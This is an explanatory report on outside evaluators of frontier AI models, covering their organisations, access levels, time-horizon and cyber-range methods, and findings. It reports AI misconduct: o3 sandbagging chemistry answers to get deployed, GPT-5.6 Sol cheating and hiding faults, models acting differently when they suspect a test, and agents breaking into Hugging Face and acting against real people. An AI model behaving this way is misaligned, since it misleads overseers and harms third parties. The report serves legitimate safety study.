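# Independent third-party evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities

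## Who are the outside evaluators, and what do they do for AI developers?

Third-party evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) are outside organisations that test the most capable AI models or examine their developers' safety practices. They look mainly for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as helping someone produce a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or carrying out long tasks without human supervision. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research, a company that began in London. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced models.

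Outside evaluators examine frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Their definition of a developer also includes companies that substantially extend an existing frontier model, through further training or by adding tools, but not companies that only build the model into their own apps.

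Much of the evaluators' work is pre-deployment evaluation, or testing a model before its public release, when the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back. This protection is incomplete because a company may use a model internally for a long time before releasing it.

### Why a developer's own tests might not be enough

Frontier developers test their own models, and in some ways they are better placed to do it than anyone else. Brundage and colleagues concede that outside evaluators generally have a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools. Outside evaluators also rarely have more than a few weeks for the job. The argument for using them is mostly about incentives. A developer wants to release a strong product quickly, but it also decides whether that product is too risky to release. Its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow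 their tests or sign off early. Close-knit teams also tend to suppress doubts, and an outsider may have expertise that nobody at the company has, for example in virology.

Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a precedent. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts, with Boeing employees acting as the regulator's representatives. In internal surveys, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The case is good evidence that commercial pressure can compromise safety checks inside a firm, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have done better. An outsider helps only if it is free to displease the client. The same paper describes how Arthur Andersen, the outside auditor of the energy company Enron, lost its objectivity.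 It earned roughly as much from consulting for Enron ($27 million) as from auditing it ($25 million).

Confidentiality is another reason to use outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator can read the confidential material and publish reasoned conclusions about it, so the public can take the evaluator's word instead of relying on a company with a product to sell.

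In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute judged the science of evaluation too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. It described these tests as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, useful for checking a company's claims and warning governments about what is coming.

### Government institutes, nonprofits and companies

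An evaluator's legal form affects who funds it and whom it answers to. It also affects which whistleblower laws apply when a member of its staff finds something alarming. The main organisations, as they stood in late 2026, were these:

| Organisation | Legal form | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government body | Chemical, biological and cyber misuse; autonomous AI; safeguards |
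| CAISI (US) | Government body | Capabilities that bear on national security |
| METR | Nonprofit | Autonomous AI and loss of human control |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological risks |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Evaluation that uses models' internals |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Monitoring of AI agents |
| Apollo Research | Public benefit corporation | Deception by AI models |
| Irregular | Company | Security |
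| Faculty | Company, part of Accenture | Model evaluation and adversarial testing |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

Government institutes can use sensitive information about weapons and hostile actors that private groups may never see. They also follow their governments' priorities, and their names have changed to match. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "pro-innovation". NIST now calls it the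 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its website. The duties listed there are nearly the same as those the Department of Commerce set out for CAISI, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

Among the nonprofits, METR has the longest record of published work with developers. It relies on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it does use free access to their models. SecureBio and Transluce focus more narrowly.

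Until January 2026, Apollo Research operated under a fiscal sponsor, an existing nonprofit that lends a project its legal status. On 20 January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Descriptions of it may therefore be out of date, and Brundage and colleagues still called it a nonprofit that same month. Apollo raised money from investors and set up a team to sell safety products, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. It argued that a nonprofit could not grow fast enough to meet the demand for its work. To protect its mission, it reserved one of three board seats for a director independent of both the company and its funders, with a second such seat once the board grows to six.

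The Enron example illustrates the worry here. Apollo wants its first product customers to be companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents, so it could end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. No such case has yet tested whether the reserved seats would be enough. The same worry applies to any commercial evaluator that hopes to sell a developer something else.

### What evaluators do

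Testing models is the oldest service that outside evaluators provide, and it was still most of the work when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2026. The developer gives the evaluator access to the model, often only through the kind of interface that paying customers use. The evaluator then gives the model tasks in a risky field and measures how well it does. Some tests also examine a model's inclinations, such as whether it tends to deceive people under certain conditions.

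Outside evaluators also review developers' own risk reports, in which a company sets out its evidence and argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. The reviewer assesses whether the evidence supports the argument. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, the risk that a model would covertly undermine the people it works for. METR's reviewers examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. They also read an unredacted version of one of the documents, so they could tell the public whether Anthropic's deletions were reasonable. METR has reviewed two more Anthropic reports since, in March and May 2026. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 report, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

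Outside evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, METR published a short investigation of how the agents had reasoned and worked together. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation under "Partnership", so OpenAI was involved even in this outside inquiry into its own agents.

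An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to internal systems and staff. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this arrangement because outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is already using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone cannot reveal.

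Early embedded work was small. METR (2026) sent one staff member, David Rein, to spend three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, with Anthropic employees available to answer questions. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI for a similar exercise. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. The larger arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in October and November 2026 grew out of trials like these.

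### From GPT-4 to regular partnerships

The field began in the summer of 2022, when Beth Barnes left OpenAI after three years as a researcher. She told TIME she left partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. She founded ARC Evals as a project of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and the project became independent under the name METR in December 2023. Its earliest listed report, dated 17 March 2023, covers OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude.

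Barnes and her colleagues first wanted to know whether a model could replicate itself by earning money, buying computing power, and using it to run more copies. They gave the models every advantage they could, including the best prompts they could find, useful tools and extra training, reasoning that a model that failed even with this help would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. The models of the time failed badly. But the researchers were open about the method's limits, and METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME in March 2024 that "the evals are not ready."

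Others entered the field in 2023. In *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn introduced a London group that would focus on models that seem to share their developers' aims but do not. In November the UK held an international summit on AI safety and began building its institute's testing team. President Biden's executive order that year led to the US institute (NIST, 2024), which announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024.

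Yet little outside testing followed for more than a year. In 2024 safety researchers complained that the companies hardly used outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 and, as far as the public record showed, had received no special access since. Google DeepMind had shared a model with the British institute, but only minimally. Developers cited practical difficulties. A company that is rebuilding its own infrastructure may indeed struggle to keep an unreleased model running reliably for outsiders, but that does not explain why access was so rare.

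METR's public list of its model evaluations supports the complaint. It has no entries between March 2023 and August 2024, after which they appear every few months. By late September 2026 the list had fifteen entries. Twelve were marked "Partnership", all for models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three were marked "No company involvement" and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. "Partnership" means only that the developer took part, not that the test took place before release.

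METR has run pilot risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Google DeepMind uses outside testers but usually doesn't name them. Brundage and colleagues found that Meta, Mistral and xAI used outside testers less consistently, and knew of no Chinese model that an outside evaluator had tested before its release.

CAISI expanded government testing in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had already renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

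The private evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio founded the AI Evaluator Forum with five other groups in December 2025 to work out shared standards. A month later Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched a nonprofit to promote outside audits of AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), its founding idea is that the companies should not audit themselves.

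### Agreements in place of legal powers

Almost all of this work depends on the developer's consent. An evaluator usually cannot force a developer to provide a model, open its offices or answer questions. It negotiates a contract with each developer that sets what it may see and publish. These contracts are generally confidential, so when a report contains little, outsiders can seldom tell whether the evaluator found few problems or the contract limited what it could see or publish. Even the US government's evaluators rely on voluntary agreements. Companies that sign a European code of practice are asked to have their models independently evaluated, but signing is voluntary.

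OpenAI had no legal obligation to sign agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026, but it was under pressure to do so. The Hugging Face break-in had embarrassed the company, and it had promised independent assessments in an accord with the White House. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* attributed the agreements to political pressure, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gave OpenAI credit for signing them when "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything".

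That kind of pressure can fade, and an evaluator that wants access to a developer's next model before release has to keep a good relationship with the developer. Brundage and colleagues see a risk that evaluators will soften their conclusions to protect that relationship, even if nobody asks them to. An evaluator that loses access can still test publicly released models, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, but by then people are already using them.

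## How do evaluators test a model for a dangerous capability?

Evaluators cannot safely let a model cause the harm they are worried about, so they test it on related tasks and use the results to infer the risk. They start with a threat model, choose tasks based on it, and establish a human baseline for comparison. They then try to draw out the model's full ability, score its performance, and judge how much risk it poses. A mistake at any step can lead them to underestimate or overestimate that risk.

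### From threat model to judgement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) designs its tests around threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to harm. A threat model sets out who would misuse the AI model, or what the AI model might do by itself, and which obstacle it would remove. If the worry is an inexperienced criminal, for example, the test should use prompts like those an inexperienced person would write, perhaps taken from recorded conversations with such users. A test also has to cover the whole threat. AISI found that models' performance varied greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

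AISI said its longer-term ambition is to decide, before each test, which results would count as crossing a dangerous threshold. If the threshold is not set in advance, anyone who dislikes a worrying score can argue afterwards for a higher one.

The tasks vary widely in cost. The cheapest are sets of questions, which a second AI model grades using experts' marking guides. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to work through many steps. Many of AISI's agent tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, where the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Evaluators also hire domain experts to probe a model by hand, a practice called red teaming. In an uplift study, evaluators compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

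AISI starts with the automated tests, which take a few days. It moves on to expert red teaming and uplift studies only if earlier results are surprising or concerning. These can take several weeks. Starting with the quick tests is sensible when a release is close, but if they miss a capability, evaluators may never run the slower ones. One of the open questions AISI lists is how far the quick tests can substitute for the slower ones.

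A raw score is hard to interpret without a comparison, and the choice of people for the human baseline can change the result several times over. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compared how quickly different people fixed problems in METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models performed as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A model may therefore be able to replace a competent newcomer for much longer than it can replace an experienced insider.

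Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Evaluators try different prompts and settings, train the model further on similar tasks, remove its safeguards, and build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in a loop. The scaffold alone can affect how well a model performs. In January 2026, METR ran the same tasks on five models using its old and new testing software, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software (METR, 2026). METR thought the old scaffold had, for some reason, led to slightly better performance.

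How hard an evaluator should try to elicit a capability depends on the threat model, since a well-funded government would put more work into a model than a teenager would. AISI said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to match what a motivated actor could achieve. Elicitation can inflate a score if the evaluator tunes its prompts on the same tasks it uses for the test. AISI and METR guard against this by tuning on one set of tasks and testing on another.

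Tasks with clear answers are easier to score than tasks without them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each of its tasks six times, for a total of more than a thousand runs per model. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. The runs should take about a day, but something usually breaks, and the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. AISI tries to save time by designing its experiments and drafting the results report before it gets the model. This also makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the data.

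The last step is to decide what the score means for safety. METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assessed two threats: that the model could automate AI research, and that it could copy itself and survive outside human control. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks about 2 hours 42 minutes long, and judged it a low-risk, incremental improvement. It based that judgment on this estimate, its earlier study of GPT-5, and its belief that OpenAI had not changed the model's design, tools or training in ways that mattered for risk.

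A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a success. Breaking into a network shows that a model can break into at least that one. A model that fails may lack the ability, but it may also have had a bad prompt, a faulty tool or too little time, or it may not have tried. It may also have failed by chance. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

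In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The model could not finish, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the network. A few weeks later, AISI tested a version of the same model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

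Successes can also mislead if the model cheats or the test is much easier than the real task. Both problems occur in the tests below.

### Autonomy: METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model would complete half the time. Kwa and colleagues built the original version from 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours. Professionals averaging about five years' experience spent 2,529 hours attempting them. Each model then tried each task about eight times.

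Models tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs for the task. The fit determines h, the model's 50% time horizon, and β, which controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent as much as going from ten hours to twenty.

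In December 2025 METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, figures that The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* also reported. Those two points are enough to recover the curve:

- A task of 27 minutes is 3.42 halvings shorter than one of 289 minutes.
- Over that distance the odds of success rise from 1 to 1 (50%) to 4 to 1 (80%). The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39.
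- The slope β is therefore 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.
- A two-hour task is 1.27 halvings shorter than 289 minutes. Multiplying by 0.41 gives 0.52, which the formula turns into a success rate of about 63%.

Each halving of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5, so the success rate changes gradually with length. By the same formula, Opus 4.5 would complete about 43% of eight-hour tasks, but its failure rate would already reach one in five on tasks of under half an hour. The reliability needed depends on the threat. A 43% success rate can be enough for someone who can easily keep trying, while a model acting alone would need to be far more reliable if a single mistake would expose it.

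The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as how long a model can work by itself. Models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of a given length, so a model's chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. When METR looked at GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

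The bigger problem is that METR has been running short of tasks that the models fail, which an evaluator needs to find the upper limit of a model's ability. Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon of 289 minutes had a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to 21 hours. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, which moved the estimate to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval somewhat. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others. In March it corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) acknowledged that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

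Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy such estimates are. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026, the method came close to breaking down. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

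| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Counting cheating runs as failures understates the model's ability if the model could also have done the task honestly. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes rewards a real skill, but not the one the task was meant to measure. METR did not treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term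 trend in AI capabilities.

METR published a new version of the measure, with much longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is a fair summary of the year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

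METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The judgement tasks partly answer METR's critics. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argued that the original tasks were too artificial to reveal much about real work, because a computer can score all of them automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, and few penalise mistakes. He also objected that the human times came from a small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point, and Kwa and colleagues had already found that models did worse on "messier" tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's chart with data on how OpenAI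 and Google use AI internally. He found that in real research, models could handle only much shorter tasks than the benchmark suggests. At OpenAI, the horizon at 80% success also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

These are good reasons not to read the chart as a forecast of when AI will take over the work of a research department. They apply less to some of the dangers that concern evaluators. Breaking into a computer network, like METR's tasks, has a clear goal and gives constant feedback on whether each step worked. If a model is strong at such problems but weak at work with unclear goals and little feedback, the benchmark may be a better guide to its ability to carry out cyberattacks than to its ability to do most people's jobs.

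### Cyberattack: AISI's simulated networks

AISI tests this more directly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that the model must attack. One range, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

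With only ten attempts per checkpoint, 6 successes against 3 does not establish that the second checkpoint was better. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes and from about 31% to 83% for 6, so the two ranges overlap heavily (both are calculated by Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples). Two models that both succeeded 45% of the time would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which the older one could not, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

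Ten attempts are too few to rank models well, but they are often enough to find out whether a capability exists. A single complete run proves that the model can do the task, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If the true success rate were 11%, the bottom of the first interval, ten independent attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one success. At 30%, the chance would be 97%.

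The runs cannot show how the model would fare against a real company. The early ranges had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text in which a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The easy targets and the token limit skew the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

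AISI also calculates its own time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate and a much tighter limit of 2.5 million tokens. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

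AISI responded to the complaint about easy targets by building harder ones. It spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave any way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI had not used the range before these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

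The result deserves some of the alarm it caused, but the test had flaws, which AISI described at length. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' standard defences for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because more money, better scaffolding or human guidance could improve on them. That is a reasonable claim about the models' general ability, but it is less convincing for this particular network, which the router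 error made easier to attack.

Realistic tests also carry risks. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These precautions are necessary, but they make the tests less realistic.

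### Biology: a laboratory trial with novices

In biology, the usual worry is that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. Models do very well on written biology tests, but laboratory work also takes practical skill. Hong and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants worked on their own on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

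The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know which group each participant belonged to. These precautions matter because many people in the field already have strong opinions about the answer. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most had ten participants or fewer.

The trial found no significant difference on its main measure. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within what chance would produce. Only about nine people in the trial finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes a moderate hindrance, no effect, and a worrying gain. They also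 ran this analysis after the fact, so it is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a finding.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It also shows that a model can score well on a benchmark without giving much practical help. But the trial's threat model was a beginner working alone, so the results may not carry over to a trained biologist who is missing one piece of expertise. The models were also about a year and a half old by December 2026, and the cyber results changed greatly in less time. Trials like this are slow and expensive, so their results will usually apply to models that developers have already replaced.

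### Propensity: would a model act against its developer?

The tests so far measure what a model can do, while Apollo Research specialises in propensity, meaning what a model is inclined to do when it has a choice. Apollo mainly studies whether a model would act covertly against its developer, for example by hiding that it broke a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. It puts the model in an artificial situation where honesty would put it at a disadvantage, and checks whether it stays honest. In one such situation, OpenAI's o3 read that its developer would not deploy a model that did too well in chemistry, and then deliberately gave wrong answers. This matters for capability testing too, because if a model is willing to fail on purpose, a low score may not show that it lacks the capability.

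In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of whether training could reduce this behaviour. They trained o3 to follow explicit rules against covert action, then tested it in a wide range of new situations. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%, which at face value is a very good result.

The difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo and OpenAI read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, and found that it sometimes remarked that the situation looked like a test. They also found that believing it was being tested made the model act covertly less often. Over one experimental training run at OpenAI, the share of cases in which the model voiced this suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6%.

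A model may therefore produce a clean result because it has become more honest or because it has become better at spotting tests. Both probably contributed to the improvement from 13% to 0.4%, and the study could not fully separate them. Reading the chain of thought helps, but it reveals only the suspicions that a model writes down. Evaluators also cannot easily solve the problem by making scenarios more realistic, since each new generation of models may be better at noticing whatever is still artificial.

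METR faced the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more concerned if a future model showed far fewer of these faults, since that model might have learned to hide them. METR had already seen Sol reason about the test environment. It concluded that traditional pre-release tests could not settle whether a model had improved or had only learned to evade detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

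## What access does an evaluator need, and what is missed without it?

More than two years before METR concluded that some questions require deep access to a developer's internal systems, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made a similar argument in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argued that outside audits of the leading models were too shallow because the auditors had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets an evaluator examine the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves) and activations (the numbers the model computes on the way from input to output), and train the model further. Grey-box access allows some of this. Casper and colleagues added the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built, tested and uses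 the model.

Casper and colleagues mainly argue that failing to find a dangerous behavior through prompting does not prove that a model is safe. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model give usable instructions for an attack, the danger is real. But if no prompt works, the right one may be among those nobody tried, because there are far too many to search. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the chatbot does not seem to pander. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether they contain any trace of a user's politics. If they don't, the auditor has much better evidence that the model will not pander to those politics.

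*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit and lists several advantages: the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, the same method works on any model whatever its design, and the developer has to expose less. These advantages matter when the aim is to show that a danger exists. But developers mostly cite outside tests to show that a model is safe enough to release, and black-box access is least suited to supporting that claim.

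### Three levels of access

By January 2026 evaluators and companies still had no common way to describe how much access a test had involved. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed one, partly because the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. They separated access to the model, information about the model, and time, and then combined the three into access levels:

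| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: outputs and chain of thought, training checkpoints, a version without refusals, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and how well they perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the methods of internal tests and the settings the model runs with | At least 20 business days |
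| AL3 | White-box: adds activations, gradients, custom forms of fine-tuning and direct access to the filters | Adds full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data, and rules for staff access | More than 20 business days |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Log-probabilities record how likely the model was to write each possible next token. Gradients show how small changes to the input or the weights would change the output, so software can use them to search systematically for a harmful prompt. Filters are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

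At AL1 an evaluator can rule out the obvious dangers. If a model fails a task even without refusals and filters, it will probably not help an ordinary user with that task. But the evaluator cannot rule out abilities that appear only after a little extra training or in response to an unusual prompt. Charnock and colleagues think AL1 may be enough for minor updates and low-risk models.

AL2 suits models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Because the evaluator can fine-tune the model, a test that finds no dangerous capability is also evidence about what an attacker could do by fine-tuning it. It is still weak evidence that the model has no backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour) and is not deliberately hiding an ability, because the evaluator may never see an output that reveals either.

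AL3 could reduce this remaining doubt by letting the evaluator look for signs of concealment inside the model. Some doubt would remain, because methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The case for AL3 therefore rests mainly on experiments with models whose weights anyone can download.

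Real evaluations have often fallen short of AL1, at least in the time evaluators were given. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But companies had already granted several parts of AL2 at various times, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach".

### The errors that each kind of access prevents

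Evaluators need a version of the model without refusals. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a low score on a biology test may show only that the model declined to answer, and the evaluator could miss a real danger (a false negative). Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with outside testers only with its safety training and filters in place and did not let them fine-tune it, so a poor result could have meant inability or refusal. Evaluators should also test the ordinary version, because the unrestricted version's score overstates the danger of a product whose safeguards work (a false positive).

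Fine-tuning can uncover abilities that prompting alone does not. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. Someone who stole the weights could do this, and so could a customer if the developer offers fine-tuning as a service. An evaluator who cannot fine-tune the model may underestimate what these people could get the model to do. Fine-tuning can also produce a false positive if the evaluator uses so many examples that the training teaches the model a skill it lacked.

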